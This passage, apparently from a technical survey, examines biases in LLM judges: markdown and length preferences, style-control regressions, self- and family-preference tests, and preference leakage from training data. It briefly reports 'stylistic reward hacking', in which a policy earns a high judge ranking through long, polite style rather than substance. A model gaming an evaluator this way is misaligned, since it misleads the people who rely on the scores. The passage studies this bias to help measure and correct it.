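$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^{\top} X,$$

where $Z_{\text{human}}$ is how strongly people lean, $\beta$ scales that leaning, and $X$ lists features such as length. If a feature's coefficient in $\gamma$ is zero, the judge gives the feature no more and no less weight than people do. With six judges, they found systematic gaps between judges and people. Because each feature has its own coefficient, the method could also detect a judge that gives length too little weight and bold text too much, which a single "style" score might hide.

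Testing GPT-4.1's preference for markdown directly would cost about a dollar. Soumik released his pairs with a scoring script, and judging the 50 markdown pairs in both orders would take 100 verdicts, at about a cent each, the rate in the earlier cost example.

### Better prompts and swapped answers

The simplest remedy is to change how the judge works. Soumik tested several methods on the same 400 human-labelled comparisons from MT-bench. The position swap method counts inconsistent verdicts as ties. The rubric method has the judge score five criteria, and the reasoning-first method has it analyse the answers step by step before deciding. The combined method uses all three. The table shows how often each judge gave exactly the same label as people, including ties.

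| Judge | Simple prompt | Position swap | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

The combined method helped Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and both gains passed both of Soumik's significance tests after he corrected for the number of methods and judges tried. Having Claude reason first also produced a gain, but it passed only one of the tests. No method made a reliable difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o, though 400 comparisons could miss a true gain of less than 4 or 5 points.

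Some of the improvement may come from ties. People labeled 24% of these comparisons as ties, while most judges labeled only 3 or 4% as ties with the simple prompt. Swapping the answers raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of ties from 4% to 13%, which brings its labels closer to the human ones even if it is no better at evaluating the answers.

The same position-swap rule reduced agreement for all five judges on LLMBar, a benchmark where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. Agreement dropped because a tie is always a wrong label on LLMBar. This matters less for a win rate, where the better policy loses half a point for a tie instead of a full one. Having the judge reason first worked much better on LLMBar and raised Claude's agreement from 74% to 87%.

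Improving a judge's agreement with people did not always reduce its preference for markdown. The combined method raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its markdown score rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning first reduced Claude's markdown score to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, so both still had a large preference. It also moved GPT-4o's length score from −0.04 to +0.26. Swapping the answers' positions, the most common safeguard, has little effect on style preferences because it doesn't change the answers' formatting.

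Researchers can also tell the judge about the bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 maths problems, added equations and step headings to a wrong answer for each, and left the right answer plain. They tested a warning in the prompt and, separately, a second pass in which the judge criticised its first verdict and decided again.

| Judge | Standard prompt | With a warning | With self-critique |
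|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

The warning lowered accuracy by two to four answers out of 500, which could easily be chance. Self-critique helped Gemma most, by 22 answers. Claude gained only four, and that gain vanished when the critique prompt asked about bias in general without naming formatting.

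All three judges chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, even with the standard prompt. This is compatible with Soumik's large markdown scores. In the Bradley–Terry formula, Claude Sonnet 4's 84% win rate for markdown corresponds to a bonus of about 1.7. If a judge recognises an error and gives the correct answer an advantage of 5, markdown in the wrong answer reduces that advantage to 3.3, and the correct answer still wins 96% of the time. When two answers are equally good, the same bonus decides most verdicts.

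### Taking style out by regression

Instead of changing the judge, researchers can estimate how much style affected its verdicts and subtract that effect. AlpacaEval does this for length. Its length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, comes from a logistic regression for each policy:

$$\ln\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \theta + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{s}\right) + \psi\, d_i.$$

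Here $P_i$ is the probability that the judge prefers the policy to the baseline on prompt $i$, and $\theta$ is the policy's advantage over the baseline. $\Delta_i$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences. Because tanh levels off, one very long answer can't dominate the fit. The last term accounts for the difficulty $d_i$ of the prompt. After fitting the coefficients, the method sets $\Delta_i$ to zero for every prompt and averages the predicted probabilities to estimate the win rate the policy would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

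Chatbot Arena's style control covers more features. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for length in tokens and for the numbers of markdown headers, bold elements and lists:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k.$$

Each $z_k$ measures the difference between the two answers in one feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of that feature in the verdicts. For length, $z_k$ is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then rescaled. Before rescaling, a gap of 20 tokens gives a value of only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

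"Does Style Matter?" adjusted Chatbot Arena's rankings, which are based on human votes, for response length and markdown. Length had the largest effect, and markdown had a much smaller one. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Arena-Hard makes a similar adjustment to an LLM judge's verdicts. The weights for length and markdown have to be estimated from the verdicts of the judge in use, since its preferences can differ from those of human voters.

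Suppose policies A and B are equally good, but the judge's liking for A's style is worth 0.8 in log-odds. That is slightly less than Llama 3.3 70B's preference for markdown. A's raw win rate is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}} \approx 69\%.$$

If the regression correctly attributes the 0.8 to style, dropping that term gives the predicted result at equal style, which is log-odds of zero and a win rate of 50%.

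The regression can estimate the 0.8 only if the style gap varies between prompts. Suppose A wins 50% of prompts where the two answers are formatted alike, 69% where A uses more formatting, and 83% where that gap is twice as large. A's advantage grows with the gap and disappears when the gap is zero, so the regression can attribute it to formatting. But if A always used five headings and B never used any, the verdicts would be equally consistent with A being better by 0.8 and with the judge favoring headings by that amount. Leaderboards reduce this problem by estimating the style weights from many policies whose styles differ.

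### What the controls miss and what they remove

Soumik's results suggest that GPT-4o's preference for markdown depends on the type of prompt. The effect was about +0.85 in log-odds on factual questions and about −0.97 in creative writing. Shared weights assume the same preference on every prompt, so an average correction of 0.2 would leave most of the bias on factual questions and make the bias in creative writing slightly worse.

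The controls can also remove real differences in quality. In the earlier example with a 69% win rate, A's answers might instead be longer because they cover cases B leaves out, and readers might also choose A 69% of the time. If the extra coverage rises and falls with length, the verdicts follow the same pattern as before and the regression again returns 50%, erasing a true advantage. With Soumik's shortened answers, the judges rightly preferred the full versions, but a length control would treat that preference as bias. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge the problem and note that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. They wanted to run randomised trials to separate the two effects.

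How much to correct for style depends on what the win rate is for. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that a correction should remove only the difference between the judge's preferences and people's. If readers and the judge both value lists, removing the effect of lists moves the result further from what readers would choose. A style-controlled win rate estimates which policy would win if both wrote in the same style. A team that wants to know which policy its users will prefer may need to leave some of the effect of style in the win rate.

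Style control can also fail in the opposite way, because it can't correct for features that nobody measured. Chatbot Arena's four features don't include emoji, links or an affirmative tone, all of which GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Habits of phrasing are even harder to count. *Not X, but When* (2026) compared Mandarin answers that use the pattern "not X, but Y" with versions that reorder it as "Y, not X". Where the contrast was optional, three reward models preferred the original order in 68 to 77% of non-tied comparisons. The two versions have the same amount of headings and bold text and are almost the same length, so style control would leave this preference in the score. The 8-billion-parameter policy that came close to o3 on Arena-Hard v2.0 did so despite style control.

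### Whether judges' preferences track substance

Even a perfect control for style wouldn't show whether the judge's remaining preference is for accurate and safe answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., ICLR 2025) addresses this question with SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which combines 19 existing tests with known answers. Its 152,380 items give separate results for world knowledge, instruction following and safety.

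The researchers compared these results with scores from the 2024 version of Arena-Hard, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Many of the tested policies were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The judge's preferences did not correlate with any of the three measures. The amount and variety of data in supervised fine-tuning, the stage where a model learns from example answers, predicted the SOS-Bench results much better.

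One of the 8-billion-parameter policies ranked above GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. Feuer and colleagues attributed this to the policy's long, didactic and blandly polite answers, and called the effect "stylistic reward hacking". They also tried replacing Arena-Hard's carefully filtered prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians. The ranking barely changed, which suggests that the verdicts depended only modestly on the subject of the questions.

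Taken alone, the judges' scores for individual criteria would have hidden how little factual errors affected the overall score. When Feuer and colleagues' four judges (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored each criterion separately, correctness had a correlation of 0.88 with the overall score, but reversing an important fact in each answer had lowered a policy's score by only 13%.

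The correlation is missing partly because fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their knowledge, which leaves little variation in world knowledge for a judge's score to track. A wider range of models might show a stronger link, but many teams that compare policies are also comparing versions of one model. The tests in SOS-Bench also don't measure tone, clarity or whether an answer suits its reader, which a judge may be right to reward. A team that wants to claim its new policy is more factual or safer therefore needs a test with known answers alongside the win rate.

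## Model families: separating favour from quality

A judge may also favour an answer because of the model that wrote it. Self-preference is a judge's support for its own answers beyond what their quality justifies. Family preference is the same bias towards answers from related models, usually those from the same developer. Both are hard to measure, since a judge may rank its own family first only because that family is better. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, GPT-4.1 scored 4.7 points above Gemini 2.5 on Arena-Hard, which could reflect self-preference, better answers or both. To separate the two, researchers have to compare the judge's verdicts with an outside reference, such as known answers, human labels or other judges' verdicts.

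### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Zheng and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, calling it "self-enhancement bias". In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested three models on summaries. In those tests, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more, according to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Later evidence of self-recognition is less consistent. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) cites two studies that found no reliable sign of it across ten models.

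Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with verifiable answers to separate deserved from undeserved self-preference. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 maths problems where exactly one of the two is right. If it prefers its own answer 76 times, and that answer is right in 68 of those cases, then 68 of its votes for itself are deserved and 8 are not. According to Żatuchin, Chen, Wei and colleagues found that most of strong judges' self-preference on such tasks was deserved.

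Even the 8 undeserved votes might not be favouritism, because a model that gets a problem wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. Chae and colleagues report that Roytburg and colleagues (2026) tested for this and attributed almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions.

For open-ended answers, researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the win rates judges gave their own answers with those from trusted "gold" judgments. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, gave their own answers higher win rates than the gold judgments did, so a reasoning stage doesn't remove the bias. Żatuchin reports that rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half in this study, which suggests that much of it was a preference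 for style.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked only at pairs of answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. They then measured how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

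These results depend on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro being right about which answers are equally good. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would seem biased against itself even if it judged those answers accurately. Also, none of the 20 judges were from OpenAI.

### Comparing judges instead of candidates

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest treatment of the problem. It covers four families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Llama 3.1 from Meta, Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, Gemma 2 from Google and Yi 1.5 from 01.AI. A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families, on 194 prompts and in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measures family preference rather than self-preference.

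Awuni and colleagues put the results in a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each candidate family. Each cell contains the candidate's average score from that judge, which they call its support. Since the two candidates in a comparison share one point, each judge's four cells average 0.5 and add up to 2. The support that judge $j$ gives candidate $c$ is then

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

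where $b_c$ is the candidate's strength in the eyes of the whole panel, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the judge's particular leaning towards that candidate. The strengths add up to zero, and so do the leanings in every row and every column.

The obvious test looks along a judge's row and asks whether it supports its own family more than the others. For family $f$, the result is

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \ne f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff}).$$

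This includes $b_f$, so a judge from a strong family will look biased even if it is fair. The better test looks down the column. It keeps the candidate fixed and asks whether the family's own judge supports it more than the other judges do:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \ne f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}.$$

Every judge in the column is scoring the same answers, so $b_f$ cancels.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row test | Column test |
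|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.160 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.057 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.057 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | +0.076 |

The row test makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair. The Qwen judge gave its own family 0.620 and the other three an average of 0.460, a gap of 0.160. But the other judges also rated Qwen above average, at 0.544, and Yi well below average, at 0.421. Yi's own judge gave it 0.497, so both families received the same lift of 7.6 percentage points from their own judges. The row test hid this lift for Yi, whose answers were weak, and exaggerated it for Qwen, whose answers were strong. Across the four families, the row test's results correlated at 0.95 with ability as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model, while the column test's correlated at −0.24.

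The average lift was 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. This is slightly more than a judge would add compared with a neutral one, because the reference judges include some with the opposite bias. When Qwen meets Yi, for example, the Qwen judge is compared with a group that includes the Yi judge, which favours Yi. If each judge gives its own family the same bonus and is otherwise neutral, this effect accounts for the entire factor of 4/3 in the formula, and the bonus is about 5 points. A comparison that a neutral judge would score as even would then come out at about 55% to 45%.

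### How well the lift holds up

The column test removes the average quality of each family, but other differences between answers could still affect the result. Awuni and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much sharing a family with the judge raises a candidate's log-odds of winning. The estimate was 0.270 with no controls and 0.301 after they controlled for ability, length, similarity of style, type of prompt and the identity of the judge and both candidates. An increase of 0.30 raises the chance of winning an otherwise even comparison from 50% to 57%.

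They also used human labels as an outside measure of quality. On the 248 comparisons where two annotators agreed and all four judges had a verdict, the estimate was 0.370 without the human labels and 0.382 with them. The labels were noisy, though. The two annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they saw, and the researchers had excluded a third annotator for poor work.

Another possible cause is that some judges are better than others at telling good answers from bad. An accurate judge gives a strong family more support than an erratic one does, without favouring any family. This may account for some of Qwen's lift, because Qwen was both the strongest family and the judge whose verdicts changed least when the answers swapped places. It doesn't explain Gemma's lift, because random errors pull support towards 0.5, and the Gemma judge gave a below-average family 0.543.

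The order of the answers had a large effect on these judges, which reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Gemma did so on 78.8%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability $p$, independently each time, it reverses with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 50%. Position must therefore have influenced Gemma's verdicts. The experiment counts reversed pairs as ties, which removes the position bias but also dilutes any family preference. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average lift was 21.1 points, but this isn't a better estimate of the true effect because those pairs are a selected set in which Qwen's verdicts are overrepresented.

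The lift also depends on the task and the judges. It was 3.9 points on prompts from WildBench, a collection of real user requests, and 7.7 on the other prompts. Without the Qwen judge, the average fell to 3.7. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges in a similar way and found lifts of 3.8 points for Gemma, 2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. The negative figure means that the Qwen judge favoured its own family less than the other judges did, the reverse of its result in the larger experiment.

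Even a few points can matter on a leaderboard. The 6.7-point lift exceeds eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in a recent AlpacaEval top ten, where the median gap was 1.09 points. Awuni and colleagues also found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when they replaced a panel balanced across families with one that included a judge from the same family as a candidate. Family preference probably caused only some of those changes, since judges also differ in accuracy and position bias. A Gemma-only panel disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, largely because Gemma chose answers by their position.

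The experiment's method is sound for testing GPT-4.1, but all four judges were open-weight models, so the results do not include an estimate of GPT-4.1's own bias.

### Familiar text

A judge can favour answers from its own model family without recognising them, because it may simply prefer text that it finds predictable. Awuni and colleagues calculated the probability that the judge assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in each answer. The typical probability was about 0.50 for answers from the judge's own family and about 0.25 for other answers.

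Adding this difference to the regression cut the estimated family bonus by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. In an otherwise even comparison, this lowers the family's win rate from 57% to 53%. Predictable answers also won more often in general, which matches the finding by Wataoka and colleagues (2024) that judges score predictable text higher whoever wrote it.

This doesn't prove that predictability causes 61% of family preference. Clear writing may be both easier to predict and better, in which case the judge would be right to reward it. Awuni and colleagues suggest testing this by changing an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same. Their measurements also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer.

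### Tastes that all judges share

Comparing judges can't reveal a bias they all share. If every judge overrates Qwen's style by the same amount, the column test counts the excess as part of Qwen's strength.

Żatuchin's own analysis suggests that shared tastes can affect models' choices much more than self-preference does. It uses data from Laurito and colleagues (2025), who had five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, choose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The same five models had written the model-written descriptions. After allowing for how much the judges as a whole liked each writer's text, and how much each judge liked model-written text in general, models chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than expected (interval −0.8 to 4.6). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's text 2.2 points less often than expected, though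 one pair of models is little evidence about families in general.

All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A policy that wrote like GPT-4 would have done well with any of these judges, and adding more judges like them would not have exposed the problem. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing between short descriptions is simpler than judging full answers. Żatuchin also declares a commercial interest, as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands.

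### Evidence on OpenAI's judges

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to estimate both kinds of preference after controlling for answer quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than their quality would explain. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Awuni and colleagues, by contrast, found a small lift for Llama.

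Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, with human labels for every pair. They first measured how much more often a judge preferred a related model's answers than people did. They then subtracted the same figure for six control judges from other families. These are the results for OpenAI's models:

| Judge | Author of the answers | Extra support, in points | 95% interval |
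|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-4-0613 | +11.0 | 8.8 to 13.4 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | +5.3 | 3.9 to 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | +10.0 | 8.4 to 11.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4-0613 | −7.0 | −8.7 to −5.2 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini leaned in opposite directions on the same answers from GPT-4-0613, so a shared developer does not reliably predict what a judge will favour. Language may also have an effect, because all the GPT-4-0613 answers were in English and all the GPT-4o mini answers were in the other six languages.

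The human labels cancel out of this measure if all the judges have valid verdicts on the same pairs. Suppose people prefer GPT-4's answers 50% of the time, the control judges 54% and GPT-5 65%. GPT-5's excess over people is 15 points and the controls' is 4, a difference of 11 points, which is also 65 minus 54. The measure is then a column test, so it can't detect tastes that all the judges share, and it can make a more accurate judge look biased. Two of the six controls, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, often failed to give a usable verdict.

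Tasks with checkable answers avoid this difficulty. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) had GPT-5.4 mark tool calls, the commands that a model sends to other software, and compared its marks with a program's. Overall, GPT-5.4 overrated its own accuracy by 1.2 points, which was within the range of its errors for four other models (−2.4 to +3.4). But an average over several criteria can hide a large bias in one of them. On sequence accuracy, GPT-5.4 overrated itself by 17.2 points and no other model by more than 0.8.

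Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. GPT-5.5 gave its own selections an average of 5.78 out of 7 and those of other models 4.92. These scores come from a single judge, and the gap may reflect better selections by GPT-5.5. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges whose ratings mostly fell on two adjacent scores, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. That average covers eight judges, so it doesn't rule out self-preference in GPT-5.5.

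In a second experiment, they told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. A selection labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher than one labelled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Pipelines that hide the models' names, as Arena-Hard does, avoid this effect.

Two further results show how much apparent favouritism depends on the measure. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges. After controlling for judge strictness and model quality, it found that the judges were slightly more lenient towards their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than other judges did but gave them lower scores.

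*PRIMEAPE* and the story experiment provide no estimate for GPT-4.1, because their OpenAI judges were GPT-5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.5. The estimates for GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini have opposite signs, so it would be unsafe to apply another OpenAI model's estimate to GPT-4.1. Running the column test with GPT-4.1 would cost roughly $23, at a cent for each of the 2,328 verdicts that a judge gives in the design of Awuni and colleagues. The test would need another OpenAI model, such as GPT-4.1 mini, among the candidates, and several judges from other developers on the panel.

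### What two judges can show

Many teams use two judges instead of a full panel. Guo, He and Quan (2026) did so in *Before Bringing It Up*, a study of how AI companions should use what they remember about a user. They wrote a prompt with instructions on when to mention a memory, and compared answers written with and without it. Five models wrote the answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 judged them.

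In a separate task, the judges rated the 400 answers written without the new prompt on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-6 Pro's rating minus Fable 5.1's was 0.27 points higher on GPT's answers than on the rest, and 0.18 points lower on Claude's. Compared with the other judge, each gave relatively higher ratings to its own developer's model. But as Guo and colleagues acknowledge, this can't show which judge was biased. GPT-6 Pro may have overrated GPT's answers, or Fable 5.1 may have underrated them. The judges may also have applied different standards unrelated to model family.

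Suppose an OpenAI judge and an Anthropic judge score the same answers from both companies' models. Let $q$ be the true advantage of OpenAI's answers over Anthropic's, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the bonuses that the OpenAI and Anthropic judges add for their own sides. The OpenAI judge's estimate of the advantage is then $q + h_1$, and the Anthropic judge's is $q - h_2$. The difference between the estimates is $h_1 + h_2$, the total favouritism, but the two estimates alone don't show how much comes from each judge. If neither judge is biased against its own side, the true advantage lies between the two estimates.

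For example, if we treat the 2024 Arena-Hard scores as ordinary win rates, the scores given by GPT-4-Turbo imply that GPT-4-0125-preview would beat Claude 3 Opus 70% of the time, while those given by Claude 3 Opus imply 56%. If the judges differed only in family preference, a fair judge's figure would be between the two. But Claude 3 Opus was also a more lenient judge, so even this range is uncertain.

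A third judge from another developer can show which of the two judges is the outlier. But it may have the same preference as one of them, so only human labels or known answers can show which judgments are correct.

### Two policies from the same family

Comparing two fine-tuned versions of one base model avoids family bias only if GPT-4.1 favours both equally, so that the bias cancels. Guo and colleagues relied on this cancellation when they compared only answers written by the same model.

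GPT-6 Pro and Fable 5.1 often disagreed as judges, even when both answers in a pair came from the same model family. When both picked a winner, they picked different ones on 51% of the pairs written by GPT and 28% of the other pairs. On the GPT pairs, GPT-6 Pro preferred the answers written with the old prompt by a net 6.2 points, while Fable 5.1 preferred those written with the new prompt by 17.5. Both margins are uncertain because each comes from only 80 pairs. Favouring the GPT family can't explain this disagreement, because GPT wrote both answers in each of these pairs. The new prompt had changed the answers in ways that the two judges valued differently.

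Fine-tuning can also lead a judge to favour a policy. If a judge favours its own family because the text is familiar, its preference depends on how a policy writes rather than which base model it came from. Of two policies fine-tuned from the same Qwen model, one can end up writing more like GPT-4.1. In the regression by Awuni and colleagues, an advantage of one standard deviation in predictability was associated with an increase of 0.144 in the log-odds of winning, enough to move an even comparison to a 53.6% chance of a win. That estimate comes from open-weight judges and may not be causal, but it is about the size of the gaps that teams often report between two versions of a model.

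The column test works for individual policies too. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a tuned policy a 60% win rate over its untuned version, while judges from three other developers give it 54% on average, 6 points lower. The team should then check whether the tuned policy's training data contained answers written by GPT-4.1 or a related model, since imitating those answers would bring the policy closer to the judge's style.

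## Policies trained on data from the judge's family

Teams often fine-tune a policy on answers written by a stronger model. If that model or another from its family later acts as judge, it may favor the layout, tone and phrasing that the policy learned from those answers, even if the policy comes from another developer.

A policy can also learn a judge's preferences without being trained on any text the judge wrote. In preference training, a labelling model chooses the better of two answers, and the policy learns to write more like the chosen one. If the labeller favours bold text, for example, the policy will use more of it.

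*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named the resulting inflation of scores by analogy with data leakage, in which test questions appear in the training data. The family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured doesn't require training on data from the judge's family. Preference leakage is harder to spot, because a policy's name doesn't reveal which model wrote its training data.

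### Six students and three judges

Li, Sun and colleagues describe three ways the data generator and the judge can be related. They can be the same model, belong to the same family, or one can be derived from the other through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.

The main experiment tests the case where the judge and the model that generated the training data are the same. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, producing six "students". They chose versions without instruction tuning so that the students would not already carry another model's style. Each of the three generators then judged every pair of students that shared a base model and so differed only in which model wrote their training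 answers. The comparisons used AlpacaEval 2.0 and the 2024 version of Arena-Hard.

GPT-4.1 was not among the judges, even in the follow-up tests, which added GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other versions of Gemini.

### One pair under both judges

These are the AlpacaEval results for two Mistral students, one trained on GPT-4o's answers and the other on Gemini's:

| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
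|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

A team that used only GPT-4o as the judge would report a modest win for the policy trained on GPT-4o's data. On 805 prompts, the 95% interval for its win rate is 51.7% to 58.5%, so the result would look statistically sound. Swapping the judge reverses the result, and the interval again excludes 50%.

The leakage score summarises this disagreement. If $W_{i,j}$ is the win rate of generator $i$'s student under judge $j$, the score for generators $i$ and $j$ is

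$$PLS = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{i,i}-A_i}{A_i}+\frac{W_{j,j}-A_j}{A_j}\right], \qquad A_i=\frac{W_{i,i}+W_{i,j}}{2}, \quad A_j=\frac{W_{j,j}+W_{j,i}}{2}.$$

GPT-4o's student has an average win rate of 45.95% across the two judges and 55.1% under its own judge, a relative increase of 19.9%. Gemini's student averages 54.05% across the two judges and 63.2% under its own, a relative increase of 16.9%. The mean of the two increases is 18.4%.

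When there are no ties, the formula simplifies. Let $g$ be the gap between the judges' win rates for one student and $m$ their average. Then

$$PLS = \frac{g}{4m(1-m)},$$

and the denominator is close to 1 whenever the students are fairly evenly matched. The score is then roughly the gap itself, here 18.3 points. Like any gap between two judges, it adds up the favouritism of both, so 18.4% is not the error in GPT-4o's figure. If both judges lean equally towards their own students, the fair win rate for GPT-4o's student is about 46%, and GPT-4o turned a slight loss into a win. If only Gemini leans, 55.1% is right.

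### Which judges leaned

| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The large scores all involve Gemini. If each judge adds a fixed bonus to its own student and has no other bias, the Mistral averages imply a bonus of about 20 points for Gemini, less than 4 for GPT-4o and slightly below zero for Llama. Three human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their judgments, Gemini again showed the strongest bias towards its students, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama.

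The fixed bonus is too simple. It predicts that Gemini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet should score about 16 points higher as a pair than GPT-4o and Claude, but for the Mistral students the scores were 11.8% and 10.4%. How strongly a judge favors its own student seems to depend on which student it is compared with.

The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't clear either judge, because comparing the two can't reveal a taste they share.

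The measured size of the leakage also depends on the judge prompt. When Li, Sun and colleagues reworded the prompt, the Arena-Hard leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini rose from 28.7% to 38.7%. We can therefore be much more certain that leakage exists for this pair than of how large it is.

### Distance, labels and diluted data

The researchers varied how the data generator was related to the judge, and then the training method, using the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini. The scores are averages over the two benchmarks.

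| Set-up | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers, with the generators as judges | 23.6% |
| Generator itself trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator itself trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Judges from the same series (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 8.9% |
| Judges from an older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 2.8% |
| Training on preference labels instead of answers | 5.2% |
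| Four example answers in the prompt, no training | −2.7% |

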